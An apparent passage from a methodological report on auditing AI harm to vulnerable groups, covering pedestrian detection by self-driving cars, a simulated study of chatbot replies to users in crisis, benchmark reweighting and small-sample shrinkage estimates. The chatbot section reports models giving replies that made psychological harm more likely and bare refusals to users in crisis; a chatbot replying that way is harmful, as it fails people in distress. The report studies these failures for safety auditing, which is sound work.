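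In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) tested more recent detectors, including three versions of YOLOv12, on 194,909 pedestrians photographed in 31 European cities. They compared the pedestrians by posture instead of age. With that many people, even trivial differences are statistically significant, so they also reported the size of each difference. The detectors had more trouble with people seen from the side, which is how a driver sees someone crossing the road.

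The same audit shows that a miss rate can depend heavily on the confidence threshold, a setting that headlines leave out. A detector gives each box a confidence score, and the analyst chooses the threshold that the score must reach for the box to count. When Khoshkdahan and colleagues raised the threshold from 0 to 0.75, the share of pedestrians missed rose from 7% to 61% for the detector ALFNet and from 1% to 11% for Cascade R-CNN. A low threshold catches more people but also produces more false alarms, and it is also dangerous for a car to brake when nothing is there. An audit should therefore use the same threshold as the car.

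Hidden legs mattered far more than hidden faces. At a threshold of 0.25, ALFNet's miss rate was nearly 30 points higher for people with a hidden knee, but only about 5 points higher for people with a hidden eye. This is a reason to worry about wheelchair users, whose legs are bent and may be partly behind the chair, but it doesn't measure how often detectors miss them.

No one seems to have made such a measurement of a driving system with real wheelchair users, although researchers have been asking for one for years. *Toward Fairness in AI for People with Disabilities* (2019) warned that a self-driving car might not recognise wheelchair users if developers left them out of training and testing. *X-World* (2021) added people with mobility aids to a driving simulator to look for such failures.

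The closest real-world test comes from Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026), in *PMMA*. They filmed people using wheelchairs, walkers and canes in a Montreal car park, annotated over 28,000 images and tested seven detectors. They point out that the standard driving datasets, including Waymo's, don't distinguish pedestrians who use mobility aids from those who don't. But their own results can't fill the gap for robotaxis:

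- The people in the wheelchairs were graduate students acting the part.
- The camera was on a four-metre pole, not on a car.
- Liu and colleagues trained the detectors on footage from the same car park on the same day, whereas the question about a robotaxi is how it copes with wheelchair users it has never seen.
- Their main score penalises a detector for confusing two of nine categories, such as a wheelchair user and someone pushing an empty wheelchair. A car should brake for both.

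The number of images also makes the test look larger than it is, because they all come from 35 minutes of video. A thousand frames of one volunteer provide little evidence of how the system would perform on other wheelchair users. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between miss rates of 5% and 10%, an auditor needs about 430 independent encounters per group. That is feasible for a company, and pooling results across types of wheelchair could reduce the number.

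Passengers need a separate audit. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification in Accessible Automated Vehicle* (2026) tested whether software could recognise the type of wheelchair before boarding, using 467 photographs. Such software could mistake one type for another, which could lead to the wrong boarding procedure. But this kind of test doesn't measure whether a car would stop for a wheelchair user in the street.

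### Eighteen real cases and 2,160 simulated users

A chatbot auditor can write the test cases. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) started from 18 reported cases in which a chatbot had contributed to serious psychological harm, three each for addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide. OpenAI's GPT-5 summarised what the chatbot did in each case and what happened to the user, then wrote five variations of each case for each of 24 types of user, defined by four age groups, two genders and three income levels. This gave 18 × 24 × 5 = 2,160 scenarios.

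GPT-5 also wrote the user's messages for every scenario in advance, following clinical models of how each condition develops, from early signs to acute crisis. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues fed these messages one at a time to four language models and had a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, judge whether each reply made harm more likely, less likely or neither.

Overall, 37% of the replies made harm more likely. The published breakdown implies about 13% for GPT-5, 34% for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, 41% for Google's Gemma 3 and 60% for Euryale, a model popular for role-play. Newer models have replaced most of these, so the rates are dated, but they show that the risk can depend heavily on which product a person uses.

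Differences between users were much smaller. The table gives the odds that a reply helped rather than harmed, leaving out neutral replies.

| Simulated user | Compared with | Odds ratio for a helpful reply |
|---|---|---|
| Child | Adult | 1.14 |
| Teenager | Adult | 1.07 |
| Elderly person | Adult | 0.77 |
| Male | Female | 1.08 |
| Low income | High income | 1.29 |

About 59% of all non-neutral replies were helpful. If the share for adults was also 59%, these ratios would put it at 61% for teenagers and 52% for elderly users. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues calculated that user characteristics explained 3.1% of the variation in outcomes, while the model, the type of harm and the stage of the crisis explained 96.1%.

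Teenagers could still face a different risk from adults in real life, since they may use different products. Suppose 30% of teenagers' conversations about a crisis are with a model like Euryale and 70% with one like GPT-5, while for adults the split is 10% and 90%. Harmful replies would then make up 27% of the replies to teenagers and 18% of those to adults, even if each model's rate of harmful replies were the same for both groups.

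#### What simulated users leave out

Because the messages were fixed in advance, the simulated users never reacted to what the chatbot said. If GPT-5 had scripted a user to get worse, the user got worse even after an excellent reply. A real teenager might calm down after such a reply, or leave after a cold refusal. The audit therefore measures how chatbots respond when a user gets worse, but not how often they cause it.

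Another problem with the comparison between ages is that GPT-5 wrote different stories for different ages instead of changing only the age in the same story. If its elderly characters hinted at their distress and its teenagers stated it outright, elderly users would get worse replies for that reason alone. An auditor could isolate the effect of age by sending identical messages and changing only the stated age. But real teenagers don't write like adults, and this test would miss any harm that comes from the way they write. Both tests are useful, but their results shouldn't be treated as interchangeable.

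The published uncertainty is also too small. The 125,715 replies are not independent, because many come from the same conversation and all trace back to 18 cases. Yet the 95% interval for teenagers, 1.04 to 1.11, is about as wide as it would be if they were. With a realistic interval, the teenagers' small advantage could easily be noise. The larger gaps for elderly and low-income users are harder to dismiss as noise, but they may still reflect the scripts.

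The judge knew the user's age and the harm the scenario was leading up to, which could have influenced its verdicts. It also came from the same company as the best-scoring model. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues acknowledge the second problem and recommend checking the judge's verdicts against clinicians' verdicts. They also tested the models without the instructions that companies add to their products, so a finished product could do better or worse.

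### From error rate to harm rate

An error harms someone only if it happens in a situation where it matters. To convert error rates into a harm rate, the analyst divides the group's encounters into situations, such as long and close range, and adds up

harm rate = Σ (share of the group's encounters) × (error rate) × (chance that an error causes harm)

where Σ means the sum over all situations. This is the ordinary rule for combining probabilities. It counts only harm that results from the error under study, so a pedestrian whom the car detected but could not avoid would need a separate term.

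The audit supplies only the middle factor. The figures below are invented, and they show how little that factor can determine.

| | Adults on foot | Children | Wheelchair users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of encounters at close range | 5% | 5% | 15% |
| Missed at long range | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| Missed at close range | 1.0% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| Injuries per billion misses at long range | 1 | 1 | 2 |
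| Injuries per billion misses at close range | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| **Overall miss rate** | 19% | 38% | 17% |
| **Injuries per billion encounters** | 5.2 | 5.9 | 30.3 |

For adults, the sum is 0.95 × 0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.01 × 10,000, or about 5.2 injuries per billion encounters. The detector misses children twice as often, but their harm rate is only 13% higher because nearly all the extra misses happen far away, where the car has time to detect the child later.

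The detector finds wheelchair users as reliably as other adults at either distance, and its overall miss rate for them is slightly lower. But their harm rate is nearly six times as high, because they meet the car at close range three times as often (perhaps where a missing ramp forces them into the road) and each miss is twice as likely to injure them. An audit that reported only overall miss rates would wrongly suggest that other adults are at greater risk.

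The analyst no longer needs to know the total number of encounters, but still needs to know the mix of situations in which they occur. Observers could estimate this mix by watching a sample of street corners, and an operator could take it from its logs. The analyst could estimate the chance that an error causes harm from simulations or tests on a closed track.

Even without knowing the mix of situations, the analyst can bound the ratio of two groups' harm rates if both groups meet the situations in the same proportions. The overall ratio must then lie between the smallest and largest ratios for the individual situations. For children and adults in the table, the ratio is 1.1 at close range and 2.0 at long range, so their overall ratio would be between 1.1 and 2.0. This doesn't work for wheelchair users because their mix is different.

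### One image is not an encounter

Li and colleagues' 44% miss rate for children comes from detectors working on single photographs, and it overstates the share of children a self-driving car would fail to notice. A car's cameras take many images of the same person as the car approaches, and its software tracks people from one image to the next. A fleet that never detected 44% of the children it met would injure far more pedestrians than Waymo's has.

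Suppose the detector misses a child in 40% of images and an adult in 20%, and the car takes ten images before it has to brake. If the misses were independent, the car would miss the child in all ten images about once in 10,000 encounters (0.4¹⁰) and the adult about once in 10 million (0.2¹⁰). Both failures are rare, but the car is about 1,000 times as likely to miss the child as the adult in all ten images, compared with twice as likely in a single image.

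Misses are not independent, however, because a parked van that hides a child in one image will probably hide the child in the next. If something like this made the car miss 0.5% of children and 0.5% of adults in all ten images, it would account for nearly all the failures, and the ratio between the two groups' failure rates would be almost exactly 1. So single images overstate how often a tracking system fails, but they can either overstate or understate the disparity. The auditor needs video, and should count the encounters in which the system detects the person too late for the car to stop.

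Other sensors can detect people the cameras miss. If the cameras miss 40% of children in an image and a laser scanner independently misses 10%, together they miss only 4%. Laser scanners may be especially useful for detecting wheelchairs. *DROW* (2016) describes a detector for mobile robots that recognised wheelchairs well from a single laser scan, and predicts that tracking would improve it further. The detector often mistook walking frames for wheelchairs, but that would rarely matter for a car that avoids both.

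Tracking helps less if the software wrongly predicts where a person is going. *Toward Fairness in AI for People with Disabilities* warned that a car might misjudge the speed and path of people who move in unfamiliar ways, and compared this to the crash in which an Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle. An audit that tests only whether the software detects people would miss such errors.

Testing the whole vehicle avoids many of these problems. For *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), the American motoring organisation AAA drove cars at a pedestrian dummy and recorded whether they stopped. The cars avoided none of the night-time collisions in 2019 and 60% in 2025, according to AASHTO Journal's *AAA*. These were ordinary cars with emergency braking, not robotaxis. Dressing the dummy in high-visibility clothing had effects ranging from better avoidance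 to a complete loss of detection, which suggests that an unusual appearance can make a whole system fail, as it can a single-image detector. The same test with a dummy in a wheelchair would measure detection, tracking and braking together.

### Reweighting a test to match real use

Safety tests tend to contain many difficult cases, as OpenAI's did, so the average score reflects the test's mix of cases rather than the group's. Reweighting corrects this by multiplying the error rate for each kind of case by how often that kind occurs in the group's use, then adding the results.

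Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks (standard sets of test cases) and found that 79% relied mainly on simple pass or fail rates. They propose

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence in real use

where the refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that the model turns down. They applied this to Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, using a public collection of real chatbot conversations for the prevalence. The model failed to refuse 2.2% of requests about self-harm and 4.9% of hateful ones. Self-harm requests made up 0.05% of real use and hateful requests 0.14%, so the calibrated frequencies are about 11 and 69 per million requests. A twofold difference on the benchmark becomes a sixfold difference in use.

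The published figures for violence and sexual content follow from the formula only if their prevalences are swapped. The prevalences as printed would make sexual content about six times as frequent as violence, but the published figures have violence about ten times as frequent as sexual content. This doesn't affect the method, but the two figures need recalculating before anyone uses them.

For a vulnerable group, the prevalence has to be measured within that group. The collection of conversations doesn't show how often teenagers ask about self-harm. If they asked about it three times as often as the average user, their calibrated frequency would be three times as high, even with the same model.

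The simulated chatbot conversations show how much the mix of stages can matter. GPT-5's replies made harm more likely 20.8% of the time at the first stage, when the signs of distress were subtle, and 6.9% of the time at the fourth. If 90% of a group's messages were at the first stage and the rest at the fourth, the reweighted rate would be 19%. With the proportions reversed, it would be 8%. Reweighting estimates the first factor in the formula above but not the last. A bad reply in an acute crisis is probably more likely to end in injury, so the group with the lower rate of bad replies could still suffer more harm.

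The benchmark also has to count the right thing as an error. Yu and colleagues note that halving a toxicity score doesn't necessarily halve the harm. Their formula treats every refusal as safe, but refusals can be harmful too. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues identified 810 harmful replies, nearly all from Llama, that mostly just told a user in crisis "I can't help with that".

Reweighting can also make an estimate depend on very few cases. If only 50 of 1,000 test conversations are of a kind that makes up 90% of real use, those 50 largely determine the result.

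### When the selection of cases creates the gap

Reweighting assumes that the test cases of each kind are typical of that kind. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) used causal diagrams in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* to show that if the data are selected, comparing performance between groups can be invalid unless the analyst makes explicit assumptions about how the selection worked. They found that equal performance is an unreliable measure of fairness even with representative data, because the groups may differ in ways that affect performance.

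Suppose a company has a classifier that flags conversations with users in crisis. Among both teenagers and adults, half of the crisis conversations are explicit and half are oblique. The classifier misses 10% of the explicit ones and 50% of the oblique ones, whatever the user's age, so its true miss rate is 30% for both groups.

To build a test set, the company searches 1,000 crisis conversations from each group for keywords. The search finds 80% of the explicit conversations in each group. It finds 40% of the adults' indirect conversations but only 10% of the teenagers', because the keywords don't include teenage slang.

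| | Adults | Teenagers |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit conversations in the test | 400 | 400 |
| Oblique conversations in the test | 200 | 50 |
| Missed by the classifier | 140 | 65 |
| Miss rate in the test | 23% | 14% |
| True miss rate | 30% | 30% |

The classifier seems to work better for teenagers only because of the keyword search. A larger test set found with the same keywords would be just as misleading. The company could correct the bias by giving each conversation a weight of 1 divided by its chance of selection, so that each oblique conversation from a teenager counts ten times. This restores the 30%, but only if the company knows that those conversations had a 10% chance of selection. Clinicians could estimate that chance by reading a random sample of conversations not filtered by the search.

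Li and colleagues' rule that pedestrians must be at least 50 pixels tall is a selection of this kind, and it probably leads the test to understate the danger to children. A person's height in an image is proportional to their real height divided by their distance. If a 1.7-metre adult is 50 pixels tall at 60 metres, a 1.1-metre child is 50 pixels tall at 39 metres. The test therefore includes such adults between 39 and 60 metres away but excludes such children at the same distances. The remaining children are closer to the camera on average, so they are easier to detect than they would be in a fair comparison.

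Khoshkdahan and colleagues repeated their tests on large figures only, to check that size didn't explain the effects of posture. That is a good check for posture, but adjusting for size would be wrong when testing the effects of age. A child's small size is one reason a car may fail to detect the child in time, so removing its effect would remove part of the risk the audit is supposed to measure. Comparing children with adults at the same distance would keep that risk in the result.

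## Estimating rates from very few events

An auditor can test a system on as many members of a group as the budget allows, but the system has often harmed two members or fewer. An analyst should work out what they can infer from that count alone before borrowing information from other groups.

### What zero, one or two events can show

The exact Poisson interval, which ran from 20 to 43 for the 30 chatbot reports, also works for very small counts. Its lower end is the expected count that would produce the observed count or more 2.5% of the time, and its upper end is the expected count that would produce the observed count or fewer 2.5% of the time.

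| Events observed | 95% interval for the expected count |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.7 |
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 |
| 2 | 0.24 to 7.2 |
| 3 | 0.62 to 8.8 |
| 7 | 2.8 to 14.4 |

Dividing both ends by the exposure gives an interval for the rate. After a single event, the top of the interval is 220 times the bottom, so the analyst learns little more than that the rate isn't zero.

With zero events, only an upper limit makes sense, so analysts usually put the whole 5% there. If the expected count is *λ*, the chance of seeing nothing is *e* to the power of −*λ*, which falls to 5% when *λ* is 3.0. This gives the rule of three:

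upper limit on the rate = 3 ÷ exposure

Suppose a robotaxi fleet has had 500,000 encounters with wheelchair users and injured none of them. With 95% confidence, the fleet's injury rate is below 6 per million encounters, so the cars could be perfectly safe or fairly dangerous.

Now suppose the analyst knows only that there were between 250,000 and 1 million encounters. The limit is 12 per million if there were 250,000 and 3 per million if there were 1 million, so a limit that holds across the whole range has to be 12. If 250,000, 500,000 and 1 million are equally plausible, the combined limit is about 8. This is closer to 12 than to 3 because zero injuries are most likely when there were few encounters.

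Incomplete records weaken the limit in the same way. If only 35% of injuries to wheelchair users are labeled correctly, the exposure in the formula falls to 35% of its original value, and the limit for 500,000 encounters rises from 6 to 17 per million.

### The seven crashes behind a 93% reduction

A headline percentage can obscure how few events it is based on. Waymo's reduction for pedestrians is based on the seven injury crashes mentioned earlier. Readers could estimate that count from the headline figures alone, "93% fewer" and "87 fewer". Dividing 87 by 0.93 gives about 93.5 expected crashes, and subtracting 87 leaves six or seven. The interval for seven events is 2.8 to 14.4, so if the human benchmark of 93 is exact, the reduction is between 84% and 97%, which is strong evidence for pedestrians as a whole.

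Very little of it remains after a breakdown by age or disability. The next table uses invented figures for the groups' shares of the human benchmark (15%, 15% and 1%) and of the seven crashes.

| Group | Expected with human drivers | With robotaxis | Robotaxi rate relative to human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pedestrians | 93 | 7 | 0.03 to 0.16 |
| Under 18 | 14 | 1 | 0.002 to 0.40 |
| Over 65 | 14 | 2 | 0.02 to 0.52 |
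| Wheelchair users | 0.93 | 0 | 0 to 4.0 |

For children and older people, the cars would still be clearly safer than human drivers, but nobody could tell which group had benefited more. For wheelchair users, the cars could be anywhere from perfectly safe to four times as dangerous as human drivers. Zero injuries would rule out a rate as high as the human one only if we would expect human drivers to cause three crashes that injure wheelchair users over the same distance. At these shares, that would take about 875 million miles, more than three times what the fleet has driven.

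Waymo points out that the federal crash reports give only the worst injury in each crash, not the number of people injured, so they can't be used to calculate a rate of injured people for any group.

### Borrowing from other groups

Statistical agencies have had this problem for decades. *Estimating subnational health and demographic indicators using complex survey data* (Gao, 2023) gives the example of measles vaccination in Nigeria, where household surveys are large enough for a national figure but often too small for reliable figures on each state. A direct estimate uses only the state's own data, while an indirect estimate uses a statistical model to include data from other states. This second approach is called small-area estimation, and an "area" can be any small group, such as teenagers who use a particular chatbot.

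The standard model, which Fay and Herriot published in 1979 to estimate incomes in small places, combines two estimates of the same rate:

estimate = *w* × *z* + (1 − *w*) × *m*, where *w* = *A* ÷ (*A* + *ψ*)

- *z* is the direct estimate, from the group's own data.
- *m* is the rate that a regression predicts for the group from its known characteristics, using data from all the groups.
- *ψ* (psi) is the sampling variance of *z*, which measures how much *z* would vary by chance from one sample to the next.
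- *A* is the variance of the groups' true rates around their predictions, which measures how much groups really differ after the regression has done its work.
- *w* is the weight on the group's own data, between 0 and 1.

Suppose a chatbot gave bad replies in 12% of a group's test conversations, and the regression predicts 6%. With about 30 conversations, the standard error of the 12% is 6 percentage points, so *ψ* is 36. If true rates typically differ from their predictions by 3 points, *A* is 9. The weight is then 9 ÷ 45 = 0.2, and the estimate is 0.2 × 12 + 0.8 × 6 = 7.2%. With about 1,000 conversations, the standard error would be 1 point, the weight 0.9 and the estimate 11.4%. This pull toward the prediction, called shrinkage, is strongest for the smallest groups.

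The analyst has to estimate *A* from the data. *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues, 2024) does this by taking the squared difference between *z* and *m* for each group, subtracting the group's sampling variance, and averaging the results. If the average is negative, the method sets *A* to zero, and every group gets its predicted rate. This can easily happen when the groups are small, because noise then accounts for most of the observed differences between them and can hide any real ones.

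The model also assumes that sampling error follows a bell curve. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (Kawano, Li and Parker, 2026) describes this approximation as weakest in the smallest groups. It fails when no harm is observed in a group. If none of 30 conversations ends badly, for example, the usual formula gives a sampling variance of zero, and the model gives full weight to a direct estimate of 0%.

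#### Why poststratification needs the missing number

Multilevel regression with poststratification, best known from opinion polling, goes a step further. The analyst divides the population into cells, for example by age, product and length of conversation, and fits a model in which each cell's harm rate depends on all of these characteristics. The model shrinks the estimated effects toward a common average, so even a cell with hardly any data gets a usable estimate. The poststratification step then averages the cells that make up a group:

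group's rate = Σ(*N*ⱼ × rate in cell *j*) ÷ Σ*N*ⱼ

where *N*ⱼ is the number of the group's conversations in cell *j*.

Pollsters take the *N*ⱼ from a census, but for a chatbot these are usage figures that nobody has published. As with reweighted test scores, the group's rate depends only on the mix of cells, but estimating how many teenagers receive bad replies also requires the total number of conversations.

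Small-area methods generally need good population data. Gao notes that agencies have mostly used the traditional methods in countries with high-quality censuses, and that these methods may work less well elsewhere. Kawano and colleagues also assume that the evaluator knows how many units each group contains.

### Methods built for AI evaluation

Researchers have recently adapted these ideas to disparity audits, where the denominator is known.

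Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, tested their method on a model that predicts which diabetes patients will return to hospital within 30 days. They treated the model's performance on all 73,988 hospital admissions as the true values, then repeatedly drew samples of 5,000 and tried to recover those values for 32 groups defined by race, age and gender. Eight of the groups had fewer than 10 patients in the sample, and one, Hispanic women over 80, had six.

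Their method fits a regression with a term for each race, age band and gender, plus one for each of the 32 combinations. It chooses the coefficients that minimise

Σ (prediction − direct estimate)² ÷ sampling variance + *λ* × (sum of the coefficients' absolute sizes)

If *λ* is zero, the terms for the 32 combinations reproduce the direct estimates exactly. If *λ* is very large, every group gets the same estimate. The researchers chose a value in between by cross-validation, fitting the model on part of the data and checking it on the rest. They also pooled the sampling variance across groups, which avoids the problem with zeros.

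Structured regression had much smaller errors than direct estimates, especially in groups of 25 or fewer. Its confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower and still contained the true value about as often as they should. But two older, simpler shrinkage methods were about as accurate, so most of the gain comes from shrinkage itself. For some questions, no method could make up for the lack of data. For example, the researchers found no detectable difference between groups in how often the model missed patients who later returned, and they attribute this to the small samples rather than to equal treatment.

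They also analysed speech recognition errors in 4,282 audio clips from only 105 speakers. When they treated the clips as independent, race and gender seemed to interact, so that the errors for Black men were not just the sum of a race effect and a gender effect. When they averaged the clips for each speaker first, the evidence for an interaction disappeared. The simulated chatbot replies and the Montreal video frames had the same problem.

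#### SureMap

*SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) similarly models a group's error rate as the sum of an overall level, an effect for each attribute (such as sex or age), and an effect for the particular combination of attributes. It estimates how large each kind of effect tends to be and shrinks accordingly. It sets the amount of shrinkage using Stein's unbiased risk estimate, a formula that estimates the expected error without holding back any data.

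SureMap can also combine results from several organisations that use the same AI model, and they need to share only summary statistics. In one test, the researchers trained an income classifier on census data from California and evaluated it in 50 other states and territories, dividing people by race, sex and age. With a tenth of the data, SureMap's average error was typically half that of the direct estimates, and it was lower in 48 of the 50 places. In a test on speech recognition, SureMap cut the error by a factor of 2 to 3.5.

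These tests can't cover the smallest groups, because nobody knows their true values. When Khodak and colleagues measured accuracy, they left out groups with fewer than 40 people in the full data. They also warn that their method is biased toward finding less disparity and could make a system look fairer than it is.

#### Newer versions

Fogliato and colleagues used the weighting formula above to estimate language models' accuracy on different topics. Averaged over their multiple-choice tests, the formula's squared error was 30% lower than direct estimates' and 20% lower than the regression's alone. *Prediction-Powered Adaptive Shrinkage Estimation* (Li and Ignatiadis, 2025) adds machine-learning predictions. Its method first uses the available labels to correct the predictions, then shrinks each group's estimate toward them.

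Kawano and colleagues' study is the most informative of the newer ones because it added the parts of the method one at a time. They estimated a language model's accuracy on 34 types of task from about 27 graded answers each. Direct estimates had a typical error of 8.2 percentage points, and shrinking them toward a common average barely helped. The error fell to 5.9 points when they also used earlier models' results on the same questions and the grouping of tasks into five benchmarks. Relevant information about each type of task therefore helped far more than pooling the types.

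However, shrinkage can't correct a biased sample. In another test, Kawano and colleagues sampled user-rejected chatbot replies about twice as often as other replies. The resulting bias persisted as the sample grew, and the 95% intervals contained the true value far less than 95% of the time. Complaints and incident reports are biased in the same way.

Other papers test whether a gap between groups exists instead of estimating its size. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) uses a standard test for large groups and a Bayesian estimate for small ones, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) says its intervals are calibrated for any sample size. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) builds on this with a measure that counts a gap only where it exceeds sampling noise. This prevents false alarms but can miss real gaps in small groups. If 5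 of a group's 25 conversations go badly, compared with 10% of everyone else's, the gap would not count, because even at that 10% rate, chance alone would produce five or more bad conversations about 10% of the time.

### Three harms and an uncertain denominator

Counts of real harms need a model that includes exposure and can handle zeros. The usual choice is the gamma-Poisson model. The count follows a Poisson distribution, and a gamma distribution serves as the prior for the group's rate. This prior is equivalent to having already seen *a* events in *b* units of exposure. If the group then has *y* events in *E* units, the estimate is

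(*a* + *y*) ÷ (*b* + *E*) = *w* × (*y* ÷ *E*) + (1 − *w*) × (*a* ÷ *b*), where *w* = *E* ÷ (*b* + *E*)

This is again a weighted average of the group's own rate and a prediction.

In a constructed example, the prior is worth 4 events in 2 million conversations, or 2 per million. The group has 3 events in 0.5 million conversations, a direct rate of 6 per million. The shrunken rate is 7 ÷ 2.5 = 2.8 per million, because the group's own data gets only a fifth of the weight. If the group's exposure is uncertain by a factor of two in each direction, it could be anywhere from 0.25 million to 1 million conversations.

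| Exposure (millions) | Direct rate per million (95% interval) | Weight on own data | Shrunken rate per million (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 12 (2.5 to 35) | 0.11 | 3.1 (1.3 to 5.8) |
| 0.5 | 6 (1.2 to 18) | 0.20 | 2.8 (1.1 to 5.2) |
| 1 | 3 (0.6 to 8.8) | 0.33 | 2.3 (0.9 to 4.4) |

The direct rate changes fourfold, but the shrunken rate changes by only a third because most of its weight is on the prior. The less exposure the group has, the more weight the prior gets. The group's data therefore don't show that exposure hardly matters or that the group is close to average, though a reader who saw only the last column might conclude both.

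If the exposure was 0.25 million and the true rate is 12, the shrunken estimate is about a quarter of the true rate, and its 95% interval lies well below 12. The prior all but ruled out such a rate, giving rates above 12 a probability of about one in ten million.

The choice of *a* and *b* is therefore crucial. They should express how much rates differ between groups. If they were set to everyone else's totals, say 400 events in 200 million conversations, the average would still be 2 per million, but the group's estimate would fall to 2.01. Those 400 events show the average rate precisely, but they are no evidence that this group's rate is near it.

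### Robotaxi crash rates by city

Insurers have used such weighted averages for a long time, under the name of credibility theory. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, applied it to 648 Waymo crashes of all severities in four metropolitan areas between June 2025 and April 2026. The groups here are cities instead of people, but the problem is the same. The weight on a city's own record is

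*w* = miles ÷ (miles + *K*)

where *K* is larger when a city's record is noisy and smaller when cities really differ. The published weights imply a *K* of about 56 million miles, so a city would need that many miles before its own record counted for half. Austin's weight is 0.12, and its rate shrinks from 10.2 crashes per million miles to 6.1, close to the overall rate of 5.6.

The mileage estimates behind these rates are probably poor. Jang estimated that the four fleets drove 116 million miles in the period, then divided this by each city's share of all miles driven up to December 2025. That gives too few miles to cities where driving has grown recently. Subtracting each city's total up to December 2025 from Waymo's total for that city up to June 2026 shows where the cars drove in the first half of 2026. Austin's share was 11% instead of 6%, and Phoenix's was 26% instead of 40%. The last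 column of the table uses these newer shares.

| City | Crashes | Jang's direct rate | Jang's shrunken rate | Direct rate with newer mileage shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 254 | 7.0 | 6.1 | 7.0 |
| Phoenix | 134 | 2.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Los Angeles | 186 | 7.2 | 6.1 | 5.1 |
| Austin | 74 | 10.2 | 6.1 | 5.7 |

The newer shares are also imperfect, because they come from only part of the period. But when they are used, Austin's rate no longer stands out, and the ratio of the highest city's rate to the lowest falls from 3.5 to 1.5. Much of the apparent difference between cities probably came from an error in the denominator.

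Shrinkage moved Austin's rate to 6.1, close to the 5.7 in the last column. This was largely luck, since the formula can't distinguish a noisy count from a wrong mileage. The implausible 10.2 was the best clue that something was wrong, and anyone who saw only the shrunken rates would have missed it.

Jang also predicts crash rates for cities where Waymo had little or no record. The median predictions for Miami, Boston and Denver are between 0.7 and 1.2 crashes per million miles, although no existing city is below 2.9. The predictions are probably this low because they leave out the effect of the software version behind most of the crashes. Miami's interval, from 0.05 to 11, is wide enough to include almost any outcome.

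### When a group really is different

Shrinkage reduces the average error across groups, but partly by making estimates for unusual groups worse. Those may be the groups that an analyst of vulnerable users wants to find.

*Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (Yavuz and Kaplan, 2026) shows how serious this problem can be in the main American school assessment, which withholds a group's average score if fewer than 62 of its students took part. In some years, this rule has left the scores of American Indian and Alaska Native students unreported in more than 40 states. Yavuz and Kaplan built an artificial student population with known scores, drew samples from it, and used a standard small-area model to estimate the scores of racial groups within each state.

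The model's 95% intervals contained the true score 72% of the time in ten states that resembled the national pattern and 50% of the time in ten unusual states. Coverage was only 2% for Asian students in Alaska, with about 26 in each sample, and 0% for American Indian students in South Carolina, because the intervals were narrow and centered on the wrong scores.

An overall accuracy check can miss such failures. *Calibrating hierarchical Bayesian domain inference for a proportion* (2025) points out that Bayesian intervals of this type achieve their stated coverage on average across groups, but not for each group. If the intervals for 19 groups always contain the true rate and the interval for a twentieth never does, the average coverage is 95%.

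#### Checks and remedies

An analyst can first check how surprising the group's count would be if the prior were right. In the constructed example, the chance of three or more events is 32% if the exposure was 1 million, 10% if it was 0.5 million and 2% if it was 0.25 million. At the low end of the exposure range, the group probably doesn't fit the prior, and the analyst shouldn't shrink the group's rate toward the prior without a good reason. But the result also depends on the exposure, so the analyst can't tell from it whether the group is unusual or had more exposure than expected.

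The best remedy is to shrink the estimate toward a better prediction. For wheelchair users, that prediction could draw on how often they meet cars at close range and how easily a collision injures them. Suppose this evidence suggests 5 injuries per million instead of 2, with the same weight as before. The prior is then equivalent to 10 events in 2 million, and the estimate rises from 2.8 to 5.2. The evidence must exclude the group's own three events, or the analyst would count them twice. Even with a better prediction, the estimate reflects little of the uncertainty about exposure, moving only from 5.8 to 4.3 across the fourfold range.

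A prior with a heavier tail makes a group with an unusual rate more visible. Suppose the analyst allows a 10% chance that the group is unlike the others, in which case its rate could be almost anything, with an average of 10 per million. The model represents this case with a second gamma distribution, which has the same weight as observing 1 event in 0.1 million. A surprising count then changes the estimate both directly and by raising the probability that the group is unusual.

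| Exposure (millions) | Direct rate | Original prior | Heavier-tailed prior | Probability that the group is unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 12 | 3.1 | 6.5 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 6 | 2.8 | 3.3 | 14% |
| 1 | 3 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 5% |

The estimate now varies by a factor of 2.7 across the exposure range, which makes the uncertainty about the denominator obvious. The initial 10% is a judgement, so the analyst should try other values.

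Yavuz and Kaplan's model uses the data to estimate separately how much each effect varies between states, then borrows heavily where the states are alike and only a little where they differ. Its 95% intervals contained the true value 93% of the time in both sets of states, and for Asian students in Alaska it cut the average error from 18.6 points to 6.8. But for groups of three or fewer students in the unusual states, its average error was 22 points, compared with 8.5 for the standard model. Yavuz and Kaplan caution that the standard model had an advantage there, because their simulation placed the true scores of those groups near the overall average. With so few students, the data provide little information about how much to borrow, so the result depends mostly on the prior.

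Whichever model analysts use, they should report both the direct and shrunken estimates, along with the count, the exposure range and the weight on the group's own data. For the constructed example, they could write, "There were 3 harms in an estimated 0.5 million conversations (range 0.25 to 1 million). The direct rate is 6 per million, with a plausible range of 0.6 to 35. The shrunken rate is 2.8 per million, with 80% of the weight on other groups." This shows readers that the 2.8 comes mostly from other groups' data, and that the group's own data are compatible with a rate more than ten times as high.

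## Combining the evidence and reporting the result

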